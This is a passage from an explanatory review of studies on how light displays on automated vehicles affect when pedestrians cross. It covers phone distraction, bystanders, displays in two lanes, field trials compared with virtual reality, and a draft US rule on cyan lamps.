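Lanzer and colleagues conclude that the positive effects of displays disappear when pedestrians are distracted. They base this on how long pedestrians took to cross and how they felt, not on when they set off.

For crossing duration, the three factors did interact (p = .039). Participants who were alone crossed about 0.10 seconds faster with the display when they had no phone task, but the display made no significant difference when they had one. Each metre they walked in the laboratory moved them 1.7 metres in the virtual street, so at an ordinary pace the difference would be nearer 0.17 seconds. The researchers tested several interactions on each of many measures, so a p-value of .039 could easily occur by chance.

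The safety ratings are stronger evidence. Without the phone task, people felt safer with the display, by about a third of a point on a five-point scale. With the task, the display had no detectable effect, but the group of other pedestrians made people feel safer. The interactions behind both results were significant (p = .012 and p = .011). People busy with a phone may prefer a familiar cue, and another person crossing is easier to interpret than a turquoise light.

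Eye tracking, which was reliable for 59 of the participants, helps explain the phone's effect. While waiting on the pavement, people spent 54% of their time looking at traffic when there was no phone, group or display, but only 18% with the phone and the group.

During the phone task, people spent about 2 percentage points more of their time looking at traffic when the cars had displays. They also made about 2 percentage points more errors in the letter task. The displays thus distracted people from the phone, which is probably worth the extra errors for someone about to step into the road. Lanzer and colleagues also consider the less welcome possibility that the displays gave people one more thing to process.

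Participants could not stop typing when a car slowed down, as a pedestrian in real traffic can. But observational studies that the researchers cite found that 20% to 30% of pedestrians use a phone while crossing.

### Billboards and bystanders

Visual noise seems to matter much less than a phone. *How should external human-machine interfaces behave?* (Bazilinskyy, Kooijman and colleagues, 2021) tested it online with 1,434 people from 91 countries. Participants watched videos of an automated car approaching at 50 km/h and held down a key whenever they felt safe to cross. Half of the standard videos included a billboard with sliding images and a flickering banner to distract them.

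The billboard and banner had no significant effect on how safe people felt at any point in the video, whether or not the car stopped. With so many participants, the study would probably have detected a large effect. But the researchers only looked over the results for signs that distraction changed the display's effect, without testing for an interaction. The setting was also undemanding, because participants could see the car and the billboard on the same small screen without turning their heads, and had no other traffic to watch.

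The same study shows that some displays can fail to attract attention even on an empty road. The word WALK in green or cyan made people feel safer when it appeared at 35 metres, as the car began to brake, than when it appeared at 50 metres. Bazilinskyy and colleagues suggest that people had trouble reading the text from far away and were less likely to notice it appearing. An early signal has little advantage if people can't read it, and a busy street would make it even harder to read.

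People waiting nearby may affect a pedestrian differently from billboards, because they can influence her decision as well as draw her eyes. In *You'll Never Walk Alone* (Alam, Dey and colleagues, 2025), 50 people stood at a virtual kerb with one simulated pedestrian, who stood still 2 to 10 metres away. An automated car approached and either stopped or drove past. In half the runs, it had a cyan light bar that changed from a steady glow to a moving pattern when the car began to brake.

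Participants squeezed a trigger for as long as crossing felt unsafe, and the researchers converted this into a risk score from 0 to 100. The average score was 34.18 without the display and 30.59 with it. These averages include cars that did not stop, for which the display made little difference, so the display must have lowered the score by about 7 points for cars that did stop.

The other pedestrian hardly affected the score, which stayed between 31.8 and 32.8 at every distance. It was 31.89 when participants could see the other pedestrian and 32.88 when they couldn't. Participants thought the other pedestrian had more effect than this. They rated the influence of that person's behaviour at an average of 34 out of 100 when the person was visible and 9 when not.

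When the car stopped, participants felt slightly safer if they could see the bystander, with a score of 25.64 compared with 28.44. But this may have been because the car stopped farther away from them, not because they had company. The car stopped 3 metres short of whoever was nearer to it. A visible bystander stood between the participant and the car, so the car stopped 5 to 13 metres from the participant. When the bystander was behind the participant, it stopped only 3 metres away.

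Alam and colleagues report averages without significance tests, and nobody in their experiment stepped into the road. Still, their results agree with those of the three-role experiment, in which people standing nearby did not significantly change when participants entered the street. But people who were walking made participants set off sooner. This happened with the group in the phone experiment and with the simulated pedestrians who walked straight into the road in the 2022 experiment by Colley, Bajrovic and Rukzio. Unlike someone standing still, a person who starts to cross gives information about the traffic, though it may be wrong.

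### When displays compete

Ye and colleagues found a clear case in which one display changed the effect of another. Participants faced a steady stream of automated vehicles in each of two lanes. The vehicles in a lane either had no display or showed a message from the vehicle's point of view or an instruction to the pedestrian. In some runs, the vehicles in only one lane yielded.

| Lanes with displays | Average wait before crossing |
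|---|---|
| Neither | 11.67 s |
| Near lane only | 7.63 s with instructions, 8.94 s with vehicle messages |
| Far lane only | 9.10 s with instructions, 9.45 s with vehicle messages |
| Both | 13.40 to 15.03 s, depending on the messages |

Displays in one lane shortened the wait by two to four seconds, but displays in both lanes made it longer than having none. For vehicle messages, the researchers' model multiplies the wait by 0.77 for a display in the near lane and by 0.79 for one in the far lane. If the two displays worked independently, the 11.67-second wait without displays would have fallen to about 7 seconds (11.67 × 0.77 × 0.79), but people waited 15 seconds.

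Ye and colleagues interpret the longer wait as a sign of higher mental load, and participants also rated their workload higher. But some of the extra time may have been sensible caution. A pedestrian who reads "Braking" in one lane and "Driving" in the other knows she can't yet cross the whole street. If only one lane has a display, she may see only "Braking".

Pedestrians with two sets of signals to read waited longer, possibly out of caution, but then crossed with less time to spare. In the near lane, the average post-encroachment time, the margin by which pedestrians cleared a vehicle's path, was 2.63 seconds without displays, between 1.68 and 2.01 seconds with displays in one lane, and between 1.21 and 1.91 seconds with displays in both.

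Eye tracking shows that displays in the far lane draw attention away from the near lane. Before crossing, people have most reason to watch the near lane because they will reach it first. Of the time they spent looking at vehicles, they gave 17% to 19% to the far lane when vehicles there had no displays and 27% to 34% when they did.

Displays on vehicles in the far lane could also mislead people about the near lane. When the near vehicles had no display and did not yield, far-lane displays that told people to walk misled 24 of the 45 participants (53%), compared with five (11%) for a message from the vehicle's point of view.

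The researchers counted a pedestrian as misled if she had looked at the near vehicles and waited less time than pedestrians normally did when the far lane had no displays. They did not ask these people whether they had misunderstood, and did not count collisions. A pedestrian who quickly and correctly spotted a safe gap would also count as misled. Still, the label does seem to capture real danger, because the people it applied to had about five times the odds of leaving the near lane less than 1.5 seconds before a vehicle arrived.

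By contrast, people in the phone experiment still set off slightly sooner in the half of the runs where all the cars in both lanes had displays. The difference may be due to the traffic in the far lane when people were deciding whether to cross. In the phone experiment, the next car in that lane was up to 14 seconds away when the near car stopped, so only one display mattered. Ye and colleagues sent a vehicle along each lane every four seconds, so a pedestrian who had finished reading one message already had another to read.

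## Do the time differences appear with real vehicles?

In two trials with real vehicles, pedestrians set off about a second sooner when a yielding vehicle had a pulsing light band. Displays save a similar amount of time in simulators. Other trials with real vehicles found no clear change, but most were very small or did not record when people started to cross.

### A driver disguised as a seat

Most field trials use the Wizard-of-Oz method, in which a hidden person drives the car while participants believe that it drives itself. In *Safety Implications of Automated Vehicles Providing External Communication to Pedestrians* (Wang, Motamedi and colleagues, 2019), the driver wore a seat cover with see-through black fabric over the eyes. *From Visions to Reality* (Lau, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) used an electric van with darkened windows and a dummy antenna on its roof, and only one participant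 did not believe that the van was automated. But in *Pedestrians’ Crossing Decisions While Interacting With Automated Vehicles* (Joisten, Theobald and Abendroth, 2022), three of the 21 participants were excluded because they had learned about the hidden driver.

A human driver can't brake exactly the same way every time. If he knows the display is on, he may also brake a little earlier or more gently without meaning to, and the researchers would attribute the time saved to the display.

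The method includes several things that virtual reality leaves out. A virtual car can't hurt anybody, and a headset shows an LED strip without the sunlight and glare that can make a real one harder to see. In the two studies by Wang and colleagues, bright light spoiled the eye-tracking data of five of the six participants in one and eight of the ten in the other. People also have years of practice at crossing real streets, and Wang and colleagues think these habits may affect how people cross more than an unfamiliar display does.

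Field trials involve only some of the danger of real traffic, because researchers have to keep participants safe. Wang and colleagues had participants press a key instead of crossing. Lau and colleagues let participants walk, but told them that the van would not stop in some runs and that a supervisor on board would intervene in an emergency.

### A second saved on a test track

Lau and colleagues tested 43 people on a closed track in Braunschweig. A van approached at 30 km/h and stopped 7.5 metres from the participant's path. It braked either early and gently, from 27.5 metres away, or late and harder, from 20 metres. A cyan light band under the windscreen was off, glowed steadily to show that the van was automated, or began to pulse at 27.5 metres to show that it was yielding. A laser sensor triggered the pulsing and recorded when people set off.

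When the band pulsed, people started 1.52 seconds after the van began to brake, compared with 2.50 seconds when it was off. The display therefore led them to start 0.98 seconds sooner, close to the 1.23 seconds that Wilbrink and Oehl found in virtual reality at the same research centre.

Lau and colleagues also report that people started earlier when the van braked late, but almost all of this difference arises because timing began later in those trials. Late braking began 7.5 metres closer to the participant, a distance the van covered in 0.9 seconds. The last column of the table below adds 0.9 seconds to the late-braking times so that all times are measured from the same point on the road.

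| Braking | Band | Start, counted from first braking | Start, counted from the 27.5-metre point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | off | 3.06 s | 3.06 s |
| Early | pulsing | 1.96 s | 1.96 s |
| Late | off | 1.94 s | 2.84 s |
| Late | pulsing | 1.08 s | 1.98 s |

With the band, people set off about two seconds after it began to pulse, however the van braked.

Pedestrians can rely too much on a display with real vehicles as well as in headset studies. Seven participants set off in front of the late-braking van before it had begun to slow, so they must have relied on the light alone. The van was then between 20 and 27.5 metres away and would have reached them in about three seconds if the signal had been false. Crossing the 5.2-metre-wide street takes almost four seconds at an ordinary walking pace.

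The conditions favoured the display because participants had learned and practised the signals, and their task was to cross as soon as they recognised that the van was yielding. People who have never seen a light band might gain less.

### People who didn't know what the trial was about

Lau and colleagues based their timing method on a 2022 trial at the Technical University of Munich, where participants did not know they were testing displays. The researchers told 30 people, mostly students, that the study was checking the accuracy of satellite positioning. Participants walked a set route on the university's grounds and repeatedly met a small electric car with a hidden driver, which always stopped for them.

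People stepped into the road 0.89 seconds sooner when the car's light band pulsed than when there was no display (1.41 versus 2.30 seconds after the car began to brake, p = .002). The degrees of freedom in the published test imply that these averages come from 23 people. Lighting only the part of the band nearest the pedestrian, to show that the car had detected them, did not lead people to step out significantly sooner than no display.

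The car reportedly braked from 20 km/h to a stop within 3 metres, which is hard to believe because it would require very hard braking for about one second. If the figure is right, people set off after the car had stopped, with or without the band. In interviews, 16 participants cited the car's braking as a reason they felt informed about its next move, and 11 cited the displays.

### Two studies that found no change

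Wang and colleagues tested six people and then another ten at three crosswalks without traffic lights on a University of California site. A panel on the car's roof showed words such as "Stopping", a pedestrian-crossing symbol, or eyes that opened to suggest that the car had seen the pedestrian. Participants pressed one key when they first looked at the car and another when they would have crossed.

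In the first study, average decision times ranged from 9.16 seconds for an ordinary car with a visible driver to 11.12 seconds for the car with the eyes. The second study added an automated car with a blank panel. Its averages ranged from 9.06 to 11.16 seconds, and decisions were again fastest for the ordinary car and slowest for the car with the eyes. None of the differences was significant. The second study's p-value of .41 fits a comparison of two conditions rather than five. The correct value would be about .6, which is also not significant.

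People took about two seconds longer with the eyes than with the ordinary car, but so few people took part that the eyes could either save one second or cause a delay.

Judging by the speeds and distances in the procedure, the panel changed to "Stopping" about 2.5 seconds into the encounter, the car began to brake after about 6 seconds, and it stopped after about 12. Participants took 9 to 11 seconds on average to decide, so they typically watched the car brake for three seconds or more, even though the message had appeared long before. They most often named the car's speed as a reason for their decision.

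Lau and colleagues describe a third trial in which the differences were not statistically significant but were in the expected direction. Faas, Mathis and Baumann (2020) had people cross in front of a real car that approached at 30 km/h and began to yield 25 metres away. People started earliest when a light announced both the car's intention and its automated mode, and latest when there was no display.

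### Raised hands, held buttons and ratings

The largest time saving with a real vehicle, and one of the least reliable, comes from a Western Michigan University study, *The Effectiveness of eHMI Displays on Pedestrian–Autonomous Vehicle Interaction in Mixed-Traffic Environments* (Alhawiti, Kwigizile and colleagues, 2024). The researchers used a remote control to steer a small automated shuttle towards 31 participants at about 6 km/h. Participants raised a hand when they felt safe to cross. They did so an average of 14.50 seconds after noticing the shuttle when it had no display, and 8.09 seconds after noticing it when it showed a flashing green light, a robot symbol and a countdown.

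However, only two of the 31 (6%) were willing to cross in front of the shuttle without a display, compared with 27 (87%) when it had all three signals. The average of 14.50 seconds therefore seems to come from only those two people and to exclude the 29 who were most hesitant.

The refusals are odd. If participants noticed the shuttle as it set off, it was still about 24 metres away 14.5 seconds later and would take another 13 seconds to arrive, which is plenty of time to cross a street. The researchers had asked participants to focus on the display, so many may have been waiting for one to appear.

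Fourteen participants came back three weeks later. All were now willing to cross when the shuttle showed all three signals, and they decided significantly faster than before. But only these fourteen agreed to return, and people who liked the displays may have been more likely to agree.

Joisten and colleagues followed 17 people, after exclusions, over three sessions within five days. Participants held a button for as long as they felt safe to cross in front of a car approaching at 20 km/h, which gives a safety score but not a starting time.

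One group saw a light that showed only that the car was automated, while the other saw a light that also located the pedestrian and pulsed when the car was yielding. The two groups' scores did not differ significantly. In the first session, people felt safe for 80% of the approach of a yielding automated car, compared with 70% for an ordinary one. This difference was no longer significant by the second session, and it may have come from practice, because everyone met the ordinary car first. The automated car always had a display, so the study can't show what people would have done without one.

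Other trials recorded only how people felt. Lau and colleagues describe a study by Dey and colleagues (2020) in which people were more willing to cross when a pulsing band accompanied gentle or early braking than when the car braked aggressively, but nobody actually crossed. Lau and colleagues also cite an early study, Habibovic and colleagues (2018), as evidence that displays make people feel safer. Such ratings can't replace measured times, since cyclists in the 2026 virtual-reality experiment liked the display and still went later.

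### The same crosswalk, real and virtual

Separate studies differ in their streets, cars and participants, so comparing them can't show whether virtual reality changed the result. Martín Serrano, Izquierdo and colleagues avoided most of this problem in *Behavioural gap assessment of human-vehicle interaction in real and virtual reality-based scenarios* (2024) by building a virtual copy of a real crosswalk at the University of Alcalá in Spain. Their experiment had 18 participants.

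In both versions, participants stood with their backs to the road and turned round when an automated car was about 40 metres away. It drove at 30 km/h and braked either gently, at 0.9 metres per second squared, or twice as hard. In half of the timed runs, a light on the front changed from red to green after the car had covered 30% of its braking distance. The researchers had explained the light to participants, and measured the time between each participant seeing the car and deciding to cross.

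With gentle braking, the display significantly shortened this time on the real road and in virtual reality. With hard braking, it did so only in virtual reality.

People behaved differently in virtual reality than with a real car mainly when the car had no display. Without the display, they let the virtual car come significantly closer than the real one before they decided to cross, and they felt less safe in virtual reality. With the display on, neither the distances nor the safety ratings differed significantly between the two settings. The display could save more time in virtual reality because people hesitated more there without it.

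Martín Serrano and colleagues combined four measures and concluded with over 99% certainty that, without a display, people were more cautious in virtual reality. That figure is too high because their method assumes that the measures are independent. Someone who waits longer also lets the car come closer, so two of the four measures largely capture the same thing. The distances alone still support the conclusion.

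### Is the benefit clearer in virtual reality?

Results from field trials are more mixed than those from simulators, but the trials also differ in what they measured and how many people they tested.

| Trial | People analysed | What people did | Result with a display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lau and colleagues | 43 | crossed | 0.98 s sooner |
| Munich trial | 23 | crossed | 0.89 s sooner |
| Martín Serrano and colleagues | 18 | crossed | sooner with gentle braking, no significant change with hard braking |
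| Wang and colleagues | 6, then 10 | pressed a key | no significant change |
| Alhawiti and colleagues | 31 | raised a hand | 6.4 s sooner, but almost nobody would cross without a display |
| Joisten and colleagues | 17 | held a button | no starting times, no condition without a display |

The two trials that found savings of about a second timed real steps into the road and tested more people than Wang and colleagues did. Their savings fall within the range found in simulators, which runs from half a second to almost two seconds. Displays can therefore work outside virtual reality too. Virtual reality may plausibly give clearer results, and there are several possible reasons for this.

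In the Spanish comparison, people seemed cautious in front of a virtual car without a display, perhaps partly because they were unfamiliar with virtual reality. Half of the participants had never worn a headset. Martín Serrano and colleagues note that the light was easier to see in virtual reality. In the Michigan trial, three participants asked for brighter displays or larger signs, visible from a distance or in daylight.

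The comparison by Fuest and colleagues suggests that a real car's motion may also be easier to read. If people can already tell from the braking that a car will stop, a display can save them less time.

Practical problems make effects harder to detect outdoors. The Munich researchers had to discard the data from one of their two meeting points, and other vehicles and pedestrians kept interrupting the runs. A simulator can repeat the same encounter exactly, which reduces the random variation that can hide a one-second difference.

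All of these field results concern pedestrians. In the field experiment by Portouli and colleagues, drivers made faster decisions at a junction, which agrees with the simulator results. None of the trials in the table tested cyclists, so they can't show whether cyclists also go later outside virtual reality.

### How the vehicle brakes

Researchers from the technical universities of Chemnitz and Berlin ran two studies in the summer of 2026 on how people judge a real vehicle's behaviour. They used an automated shuttle on a campus in Chemnitz, according to a press release, idw's *How Should Automated Vehicles Interact with Pedestrians?* (2026). One study varied how the shuttle braked and how far from the participant it stopped. Both factors substantially affected how people rated the encounter.

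The other study presented the shuttle as automated, driven by a person on board, or steered remotely. This had no significant influence on how people experienced the encounter. When the shuttle drove faster, they felt slightly less safe and comfortable but found the encounter more efficient.

These results are preliminary, and the press release gives neither crossing times nor the number of participants. The results fit what people in Munich and California said about relying on a car's braking and speed. They don't show how much time a carmaker could save pedestrians by changing how its cars brake, or whether adding a display would save them any more.

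### Displays and lamps already on the road

Waymo's driverless taxis already have a display on the rooftop sensor dome that can signal to pedestrians that the car is yielding. This makes it an intention-based display, but none of the trials described here tested it.

Mercedes-Benz's turquoise lamps show only that the car is driving itself. The company tried them in California and Nevada between 2023 and 2025 on cars with Drive Pilot, its automated driving system, according to the motoring journalist Potter in *Feds Wants Robotaxis To Use Cyan Lights To Signal Self-Driving Mode*.

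The United States may soon have a standard for such lamps. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) had already said it would amend its lighting standard, FMVSS 108, for automated vehicles without manual controls. It announced a draft on 23 October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Draft Would Allow Cyan Lamps When Occupants Aren’t Expected to Monitor* (2026). The draft was still a proposal at the end of October. Once it appears in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, the public will have 30 days to comment, and the agency will then decide whether to adopt it.

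Under the draft, carmakers could choose to fit four to eight cyan lamps, one or two each at the front, at the rear and on each side. The lamps would have to glow steadily, and would come on only when the automated system is driving and nobody is expected to watch the road. Potter adds that carmakers could not put extra cyan lights along the body.

The time savings from pulsing bands don't apply to these lamps, because the lamps show the car's mode and not what it is about to do. Lau and colleagues tested a similar signal, a steady cyan band showing that the van was automated. People set off after 2.66 seconds with the steady band and 2.50 seconds with no light, not a significant difference. They also rated the van's behaviour as slightly less reassuring with the steady band, at 4.42 out of 7 compared with 4.88. The researchers suggest that participants, who knew the band could pulse, were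 waiting for it to pulse. People who have seen only steady lamps would not expect that.

If the agency adopts the draft unchanged, it would also affect intention displays. The pulsing cyan band that runs around the car in several experiments seems to break two of the draft's conditions, so designers might need another colour or kind of signal. A steady cyan light could no longer mean "yielding", as it did for Almeida and colleagues' participants, because a car with its mode lamps on would show the same colour whether or not it was going to stop.
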